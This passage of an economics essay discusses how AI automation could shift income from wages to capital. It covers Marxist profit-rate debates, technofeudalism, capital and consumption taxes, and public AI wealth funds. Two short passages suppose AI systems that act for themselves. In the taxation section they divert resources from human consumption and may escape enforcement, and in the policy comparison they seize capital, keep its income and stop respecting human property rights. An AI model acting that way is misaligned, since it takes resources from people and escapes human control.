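The middle column shows Okishio's case. Seed has replaced labour, as in Marx's account, but profit rises because workers produce much more for the same pay. In the last column, workers win a pay rise large enough to keep their share of output, and the profit rate falls even though the new method is cheaper at the old wage. Basu and Orellana (2022), in *Marx after Okishio*, derive general conditions under which this happens. *The Dynamics of the Profit Rate in an Extended Okishio Framework* (2025) also lets wages rise with productivity, and the path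 of profits in its model depends on how strongly wages respond.

Marx's conclusion can therefore hold if workers keep their bargaining power. Automation that makes workers easy to replace would weaken that power, so it would tend to produce the result in the middle column. If a third method needed 60 tonnes of seed and no workers, owners would make 40 tonnes of profit, a return of 67 per cent. Marx's theory implies that this economy creates no surplus value, but its owners would still have more grain at the end of each year than at the start. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev made essentially this point in 1898, using the example of machines that produce other machines.

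Some Marxists reject Okishio's method. Freeman argues in *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem* that the profit rate must fall at a constant real wage for as long as capital keeps accumulating in value terms. He measures capital by what it was worth when firms bought it, while Okishio uses what it would cost now. A company that bought AI chips in 2024 and now competes with owners of newer, cheaper ones may well earn a poor return on its original outlay. But this loss on old equipment is little guide to what a new investor would earn, and firms can allow for it before they buy.

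Scarcity of natural resources is a better reason to expect lower profits. *The Okishio Theorem*, an article by a critic, notes that the theorem also assumes that production uses no natural resources. If land or energy became scarce, their owners could take income that would otherwise go to firms as profit. However, American companies have earned high returns since the pandemic, so there is no sign yet of a falling profit rate.

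### Competition among AI suppliers

AI companies could also lose their profits through ordinary competition. Varoufakis (2026), an economist and former Greek finance minister, argues in *Can we escape AI slavery?* that this has already begun. He points to January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek offered a free service about as good as ChatGPT that had cost far less to produce. In his view, large technology companies then realised they could not make lasting profits from subscriptions. He adds that the cost of language models grows exponentially while subscription revenue grows roughly in a straight line.

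In *Umělá inteligence a iluze produktivity*, a November 2026 article for a Czech newspaper, he predicted more broadly that AI would greatly raise output per unit of labour, but that total wages and the profit rate of capitalist firms would both fall steeply.

Lower profits for AI suppliers do not imply lower profits across the economy. If competition cuts the price of an AI service from 80 to 30, the supplier receives 50 less per sale and the business buying it saves 50, which it may keep or pass on to its customers. Cheap AI can therefore ruin investors in AI companies while raising profits elsewhere. It would reduce profits generally only if competition were just as strong in other industries, and even then investors would stop investing once returns fell below what they required.

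Varoufakis may also have dismissed AI subscriptions too early, since the evidence on competition between suppliers is mixed and investors in Anthropic evidently expect large profits.

### What private ownership would be for

Schumpeter, an Austrian-born economist, thought capitalism would fall because of its own success. *Big Tech are the new Soviets* (Varoufakis, 2025) presents him as a defender of monopolies, whose profits pay for research. But Schumpeter also argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms would make the entrepreneur redundant.

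Schumpeter thought business owners owed their income and social standing to entrepreneurs, who introduced new products and methods despite resistance. He argued that teams of salaried specialists in large companies were turning this work into a routine, and that shareholders felt little attachment to companies they owned but did not run. In his view, the business class would lose its authority once it no longer did anything distinctive, as knights had when warfare changed. Few people would then defend private ownership against its critics, and he expected socialism to follow.

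Rich countries did not take that path in the eight decades after he wrote, and founders still matter a great deal. But machines that could invent products, manage companies and choose investments would fit his argument far better than the research departments of the 1940s did. Nobody could then defend an owner's income as a reward for hard work or good judgement.

Trammell and Patel think that efficiency alone would then favour central ownership, because investing has fixed costs. Assessing a company properly might cost $1 million, which is 10 per cent of a $10 million fund but only 0.01 per cent of a $10 billion one. Trammell argues that people would hand their capital to a few large investors in return for a share of the proceeds if they could do so safely and at no cost. The logical end point is a single owner, such as the state, which could divide the income equally.

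State ownership does not have to mean central planning. Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital, but AI entrepreneurs compete, try out new products and respond to local prices. Citizens receive money and decide what to buy and how to vote, but take no part in production decisions. This would abolish private ownership and wage labour while keeping competition and prices.

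The efficiency case is weaker than it first appears. Large investors earn more partly because they can invest in promising companies before others do. This advantage over other investors would disappear if there were only one investor. And if a single owner rejected a good idea, nobody else could fund it.

Trammell and Patel think the main reason to keep private property would be to spread what they call "real power". Hayek similarly argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that private property protects even people who own none, because it prevents any one authority from controlling everyone's livelihood. If the state owned every machine and paid every income, an opposition party or newspaper would need the government's money and equipment to criticise it.

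This is a good argument against a single owner, but it doesn't justify every form of private ownership. Ten families who owned everything could make people almost as dependent as a state could. Small shareholders also have little power if their shares carry no votes, as with most of the shares in Meta's October 2026 offering. Private ownership would disperse power only if many people owned capital and had a say in its use.

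### Whether rent has already replaced profit

Varoufakis argues that a system he calls technofeudalism has already replaced capitalism. His argument depends on the difference between profit and rent. Profit here means what a firm earns by producing something and selling it in competition with others. Rent is what someone earns by controlling access to something others need and cannot easily reproduce, such as land.

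For example, an online shop might take $40 of the $100 that a customer pays for an espresso machine. If running the shop costs $15 per sale, including a normal return on its equipment, and no rival can force the fee down, the other $25 is rent. Varoufakis says that Amazon takes up to 40 per cent, and he treats the commission as rent.

Varoufakis (2026), in *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism*, sets out the argument for Marxist readers:

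1. Capitalism depends on markets, where buyers and sellers can deal with one another directly.
2. On a platform such as Amazon, they meet only if an algorithm matches them, much as Soviet planners matched factories with customers.
3. The platform's machines, which he calls cloud capital, produce nothing for sale. They learn what users want and steer their behaviour.
4. Users improve these machines without pay, through every click and review, and so make it harder for themselves to leave.
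5. Platform owners can therefore take a growing part of what ordinary firms produce, and rent displaces profit as the main source of wealth.

He expects platforms and ordinary firms to go through cycles like those of predators and prey, until rents and profits both collapse because too little spending power is left. His argument combines Marx's falling profit rate with the demand argument, so the same replies apply, namely that machines can yield a profit without workers and that owners can spend what workers no longer earn.

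The writer Evgeny Morozov argued in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022) that technology companies are ordinary capitalists. A landlord can collect rent without doing any work, but Alphabet raised its spending on research and development from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people. Profit also does not become rent when a company has no workers. An automated car wash is still a business, and Marx wrote that a capitalist with no employees would earn profit.

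Morozov sees Google as a producer of search results, which it gives away to sell advertising. Varoufakis answers that a product nobody pays for is not a commodity, and that Google's machines, unlike a television channel, hold a personal dialogue with each user. But Google does sell the advertising, and free television was also funded by companies buying advertisements. Varoufakis also accepts that the technology companies invest as ruthlessly as Ford once did, which makes the comparison with feudal lords harder to defend.

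In August 2025 Morozov cited the AI boom as further evidence for his view, including price wars over AI services and the $320 billion that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend on AI infrastructure that year. In *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025), the economist Cédric Durand replied that feudal lords also spent heavily on castles and wars to outdo each other. He thinks payments to technology companies discourage investment elsewhere. As evidence, he cites the slowdown in productivity growth since the 1990s and the fact that private investment in Europe and the United States, net of depreciation, never recovered from the 2008 financial crisis.

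Durand's figures end in 2024, and he acknowledges that finance, inequality and government policy also affected them. More recent American data support his argument less. The same four companies were on course to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, and output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle. In a November review of Varoufakis's book in *Rezension*, the historian Andrea Komlosy (2026) also sides with the view that today's economy is still capitalist, because the cloud has data centres and profits behind it.

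Private owners still hold the platforms, and most people still live on wages, so two of the three features of a capitalist market system remain. Varoufakis's argument is more convincing about the third, coordination by competing firms and prices. A seller who can reach customers only through one platform has to accept its terms. But the comparison with Soviet planning goes too far, because independent sellers on Amazon set their own prices and may also sell elsewhere, which Soviet factories could not do.

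AI could make platforms more powerful. Varoufakis expects assistants to remember years of a person's habits and conversations, until switching to another feels like a divorce. Companies have begun to combine assistants with shopping. In September 2025, OpenAI started letting American users buy from some sellers inside ChatGPT and charged the sellers a fee.

A fee alone does not show that OpenAI is collecting rent, since the service costs money to run. Rent would be the more likely explanation if fees rose while running costs fell, and sellers kept paying because their customers would not leave the assistant. If customers could easily move their history to a rival assistant, competition would push fees back towards the cost of running the service.

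## Taxes and ownership reforms, and what they would leave of the market system

Governments could share the gains from AI with or without changing who owns the capital. Taxes and cash payments redistribute income but leave capital privately owned. Capital grants and public wealth funds give more people a claim on capital. Large government stakes in AI companies and publicly owned compute also give officials a say in how companies use capital.

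| Measure | Who owns the capital | Who decides how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on capital, inheritance or consumption | private owners | private owners |
| Capital grants | private owners, but more of them | private owners, often through fund managers |
| Wealth fund with small stakes in many companies | the public and private owners | mostly company managers |
| Large government stake with votes | the public and private owners | managers and officials |
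| Public compute | the state | officials |

All of these measures are compatible with competing firms and market prices. Their effect on wage labour depends mostly on the size of the payments, since hardly anyone could give up a job for $1,000 a year but many people could for $50,000.

### Taxes on large fortunes

Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Their reasoning applies to the two families who each earn 10 per cent a year on their capital, one saving 80 per cent of its income and the other 40 per cent. To keep the high saver's fortune from growing faster than the other family's, a government would have to take 5 per cent of it every year, which is half the high saver's income. If the high saver still saved 80 per cent of its remaining income, its fortune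 would grow by 4 per cent a year.

Such a tax would slow growth far more in an automated economy than it would today. Growth in rich countries now comes mainly from better technology, so saving less makes a country poorer but doesn't permanently slow its growth. In a standard growth model in which capital receives a third of income, halving the savings rate eventually lowers output by about 29 per cent. In a fully automated economy, machines build more machines, and growth depends directly on how much owners reinvest. If nearly all capital belonged to families like the high saver, and people spent the tax money they received, growth would fall from 8 to 4 per cent a year. After 50 years the economy would be 7 times its original size instead of 47 times.

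Trammell and Patel would accept such a drawback because they want to spread not just income but also ownership and the power that comes with it. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, perhaps starting with a grant to every newborn. People seem to care less about their heirs' spending than their own, and roughly half of what they leave is money they had expected to live long enough to spend. Taxing bequests should therefore reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive.

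American policy has moved in the opposite direction. The amount exempt from federal estate tax was due to fall by about half in 2026, but a law passed in July 2025 raised it to $15 million per person.

### A flat tax on consumption

A flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds paid out equally, would avoid the harm to growth that comes from taxing income from capital. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 10 per cent a year. If a consumption tax doubles all prices, they can buy $50 worth of goods today or $55 worth next year, so waiting still gets them 10 per cent more. Under a 50 per cent tax on income from capital, they could buy $100 worth today or $105 worth next year, which halves the reward for waiting.

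Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a single tax on the capital people already own:

equivalent rate = consumption tax ÷ (1 + consumption tax)

A tax that doubles prices therefore works like a 50 per cent tax on both. This is why it does so little harm to saving, but also why owners would lose a great deal if a government introduced it without warning.

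The tax would not stop wealth from concentrating. The high saver spends only a fifth of its income, tax included, so its fortune still grows by 8 per cent a year. Families who spend all their income, including the equal payments, might live comfortably but would never own any capital. Trammell concludes that anyone who objects to concentrated ownership itself, and not just to unequal incomes, needs a tax with higher rates on larger fortunes.

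### Public finance when labour income shrinks

Governments would need new sources of revenue even if they did not care about inequality. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labour income could raise as a share of output:

maximum revenue = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people change their working hours when their take-home pay changes. The table sets it at 0.5.

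| Labour's share of income | 60% | 30% | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rate that raises the most | 77% | 87% | 91% | 98% |
| Maximum revenue, as a share of output | 46% | 26% | 18% | 5% |

All American taxes now raise about 25 per cent of GDP. Once labour's share fell below about 29 per cent, no tax on labour alone could raise 25 per cent of GDP. If output had grown enormously by then, labour taxes might still bring in more dollars than they do today.

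Korinek and Lockwood propose that governments rely mainly on consumption taxes at that stage. They estimate that a tax of about 37.5 per cent, added to prices, could replace all current American taxes. High rates would encourage people to evade the tax or do more for themselves at home, so governments might also have to tax capital income. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents, such as income from land or a monopoly, because a tax on rent does not discourage investment.

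They distinguish between taxes on AI that sound alike. A token tax is a charge on the text or other output that a model produces. If only final consumers pay it, it works like any other consumption tax. They would mostly keep a tax on chips or robots for a later stage, because it raises the cost of investment.

In that later stage, AI systems act for themselves and use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax would not reach those resources, so governments would have to tax the systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent. This result assumes that people can still enforce the tax on the systems.

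### How quickly capital could leave

A tax on capital raises little if investors build elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with the same amount of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. Existing machines stay where they are, but the low-tax country will hold twice as much capital as the high-tax one after:

years = ln(1.5) ÷ (return after depreciation + depreciation rate)

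| Return after depreciation | 5% | 5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation rate | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Time until one country holds twice as much | 8.1 years | 1.2 years | 5 months |

The middle column uses a depreciation rate that Trammell cites for AI chips. Chip owners can leave a country quickly, even at ordinary returns, by not replacing the chips there.

Capital now needs skilled workers nearby, which limits where investors can put it. Robot factories could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even at sea or in space. For now, rich countries can also punish tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened to take 30 per cent of American payments to foreign banks that hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. In an automated world, a haven might attract so much capital that its economy outgrew those of the countries trying to punish it.

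Countries already find it difficult to coordinate taxes. More than 130 agreed in 2021 on a 15 per cent minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals, but in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main rules.

Land cannot move, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But nobody would want to own a field that earned $1,000 a year if the tax on it were higher. Taxes on natural resources therefore cannot raise more than the resources earn. Excluding urban land, those earnings are now at most about 5 per cent of income.

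### Whether workers would pay a tax on capital

Even a worldwide tax on capital could hurt workers while production still needs their labour. Albrecht points out that savers who find the return too low can avoid the tax by spending their money instead. Less capital then gets built, so each worker has less equipment and earns less.

Suppose savers insist on a return of 5 per cent after tax, capital does not wear out, and owners of capital always receive a third of income. A 20 per cent tax on capital income then raises the pre-tax return that firms must pay from 5 to 6.25 per cent.

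| | No tax | 20% tax, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Value of capital | 667 | 477 |
| Total income | 100 | 89 |
| Wages | 67 | 60 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 6 |
| Wages and tax revenue together | 67 | 66 |

A tax on capital leaves workers slightly worse off even if they receive all the revenue. Albrecht adds that the harm is greater when firms can more easily substitute between capital and labour, because they then cut back more on capital when it becomes more expensive. The conditions that would make capital's share of income rise sharply would therefore make taxing capital more harmful to workers.

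The result depends on savers not accepting a return below 5 per cent, which Albrecht calls a reasonable long-run benchmark. If half of bequests are accidental, some saving would continue at a lower return. The full loss would also take many years to appear. Workers would gain until then, because the tax would raise 6.7 at first and wages would not yet have fallen. Once people earned almost nothing from work, they would have little to lose in wages, and the main harm from the tax would be slower growth.

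### A comparison of redistributive policies

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, September 2026) compares the main proposals within one framework. In this framework, production needs both physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and cognitive work, which people or AI software can do. Neither can replace the other. The ability to work is spread fairly evenly, since everyone has one brain, but ownership of capital is concentrated, and ownership of AI software even more so.

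If some essential tasks always need people, labour keeps a substantial share of income. If AI can do every essential task, software becomes abundant and the hardware that runs it becomes the bottleneck. The owners of physical capital then receive nearly all income, while the shares of both labour and software shrink towards zero. The policies affect inequality in much the same way in both cases.

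| Policy | Ownership of capital | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | more equal | lower |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out equally | unchanged | lower |
| Tradable permits to build chips and robots, with the revenue paid out equally | unchanged | lower |
| Tax on land, energy or consumption, paid out equally | unchanged | somewhat lower |
| Token tax, paid out equally | unchanged | no lasting change |

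Universal basic capital gives everyone a claim on part of the income from capital. Growiec and colleagues say the policy would lose its effect if people could sell or accumulate these claims. Roemer's coupons differ from ordinary shares by the same restriction. Payments from universal basic capital grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas capital owners could lobby to keep a cash payment from rising.

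The framework does not estimate the size of effects, and it leaves out market power. If a few suppliers could keep the price of AI high, software might continue to receive a large share of income, and a token tax would still work. Korinek and Lockwood view such a tax more favourably because they are asking how to raise revenue without discouraging investment.

Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which AI systems control part of the capital and keep its income for their own purposes. For people, the effect is the same as if foreigners owned that capital. In a hypothetical economy of ten households, each earns 3 from work, and one also receives 70 from capital, giving it about 24 times the income of each of the others. If AI systems took over 90 per cent of the capital, the richest household would receive 10 in total, about three times as much as each of the others. Inequality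 among people would fall sharply, but their combined income would fall from 100 to 37.

If AI systems also stopped respecting human property rights, no tax or grant would help. Growiec and colleagues leave that case out of their comparison of policies.

### The Norwegian and Alaskan funds

Norway and Alaska have run public wealth funds for decades. Norway's is worth more than $2 trillion, according to a statement by US senator Bernie Sanders in *Sen. Bernie Sanders is proposing a new bill* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Since 2017, Norwegian governments have followed a guideline of spending about 3 per cent of the fund a year. For a $2 trillion fund, that is $60 billion a year, or nearly $11,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The money pays for public services rather than cheques to citizens, so most Norwegians still live on wages.

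Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, spread over thousands of companies. It votes at shareholder meetings but controls none of these companies. Norway has therefore acquired an enormous amount of capital without replacing private managers or competition.

Alaska pays its residents dividends directly from a fund that voters created in 1976, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000. The dividend for 2025 was also $1,000, although prices had more than tripled since 1982. The fund had grown to more than $80 billion, but since 2016 politicians have paid residents less than the old formula would have given them and have used most of the available money for public services.

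The Alaskan dividend has not undermined wage labour. Jones and Marinescu found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* that the dividend had no effect on total employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. A payment large enough to live on might affect employment very differently.

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies do not fit this model. Unlike AI, oil deposits cannot be moved to another country, and both governments owned most of the oil before companies extracted it. Norway also invested income from one risky industry in thousands of companies, whereas a fund of AI shares would keep the public's money in the industry that the fund was meant to insure them against. But such a fund would pay out most if AI took a large share of income away from workers, which is when Korinek and Lockwood think people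 would most need the insurance.

### Grants, stakes and public compute since 2025

The United States has already introduced a small capital grant. Under the tax law of July 2025, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7 per cent a year, each grant would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18. The accounts hold ordinary shares, which their owners can eventually sell, so the grants spread private ownership but do not keep holdings equal. Britain made similar grants to children born from 2002, but a new government stopped them for children born after the start of 2011.

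The American government has also bought into companies. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would turn $8.9 billion of subsidies into just under 10 per cent of the company's shares, at $20.47 each. The shares were worth far more by the end of the year. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake has given it a share of Intel's gains but little control over the company.

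In June 2026 President Donald Trump said he wanted the public to become partners in the leading AI companies, telling reporters, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). *美国版“AI全民红利”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that his administration had by then invested in nearly ten companies, many of them in critical minerals. But the administration had not said how large a stake in AI companies it wanted or how it would get one.

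Sanders has proposed a much larger transfer. His bill of 18 June would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a single tax (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public has a claim to the stock because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. In a July survey, 69 per cent of Americans supported such a transfer (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). But the bill had little chance of becoming law because Republicans controlled Congress and were sceptical from the start.

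The promised payments also look too high for now. Paying out 5 per cent of a $7 trillion fund would cost $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each American. If the companies paid this as a dividend, they would owe the same amount to their private shareholders, for a total of $700 billion. The largest technology companies have far less free cash flow than that, because they spend most of what they earn on data centres. The fund would therefore have to sell shares each year, and it would keep its value only if the price of its remaining shares kept rising.

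Sanders's Senate office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public would still lose the income from them if their value collapsed.

AI companies have also made proposals. OpenAI called for a public wealth fund in April 2026. In July its head, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies give the government 5 per cent of their shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). If the plan covered the same companies as Sanders's bill, the shares would be worth about $700 billion, and paying out 5 per cent of that value each year would give each American about $100 a year.

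OpenAI's history is a reason not to rely on voluntary promises. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said that anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it removed the caps and instead gave the non-profit about 26 per cent of the company. That stake was then worth about $130 billion, so the public-interest share is substantial, but OpenAI replaced its original commitment before paying anything out under it.

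Public investment in computing remains tiny compared with private investment. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in Bristol in July 2025, cost £225 million, about 0.04 per cent of what the five largest American builders of AI data centres were expected to spend in 2026. It gives researchers access to about 5,400 advanced chips, but no leverage over commercial suppliers. California passed a law in September 2025 to plan a public computing cluster but has not yet built it.

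### Political control and competition

Sanders's bill would go further than Norway's fund by using the shares to influence the companies. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list drawn up by Congress, and they could use the fund's votes to block decisions they considered harmful. The Washington Examiner describes their influence as sweeping in *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. According to Wallstreetcn, David Sacks, who previously led White House AI policy, fears that public ownership would merge state and corporate power and make mass surveillance easier.

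Defenders of public stakes see the influence that comes with them as one of their benefits. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook what such stakes could do for civic life. A commission could also stop a company from taking risks that its private owners would accept. But a president whose party controlled the Senate could fill the commission with allies. Alaska's experience also suggests that politicians will use a fund's money for their own priorities unless the law firmly prevents it.

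A government stake could also protect the companies. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have a reason never to let them fail. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want a public shareholder as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Either form of protection would make it harder for new rivals to displace them.

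Foreign competition limits how much a government can take. A single tax on existing shares cannot discourage investment that companies have already made, but investors would expect another. If the government took half of a company's stock once its sales passed $200 million, an investor who would otherwise pay $100 for part of a promising start-up might pay only about $50. Founders would then have good reason to start their next company abroad. The government could avoid this by buying shares at market prices, but half of the companies' shares would cost $7 trillion, and the national debt is already about $40 trillion.

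A fund that owned half of every large AI company would also weaken competition between them. If one company cut prices to win customers from another, the fund would lose on the second much of what it gained on the first, so it would have little reason to encourage price cuts. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that overlapping shareholders had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent, though other economists dispute the finding. Those shareholders were investment funds with much smaller stakes, and none could block a company's decisions alone.
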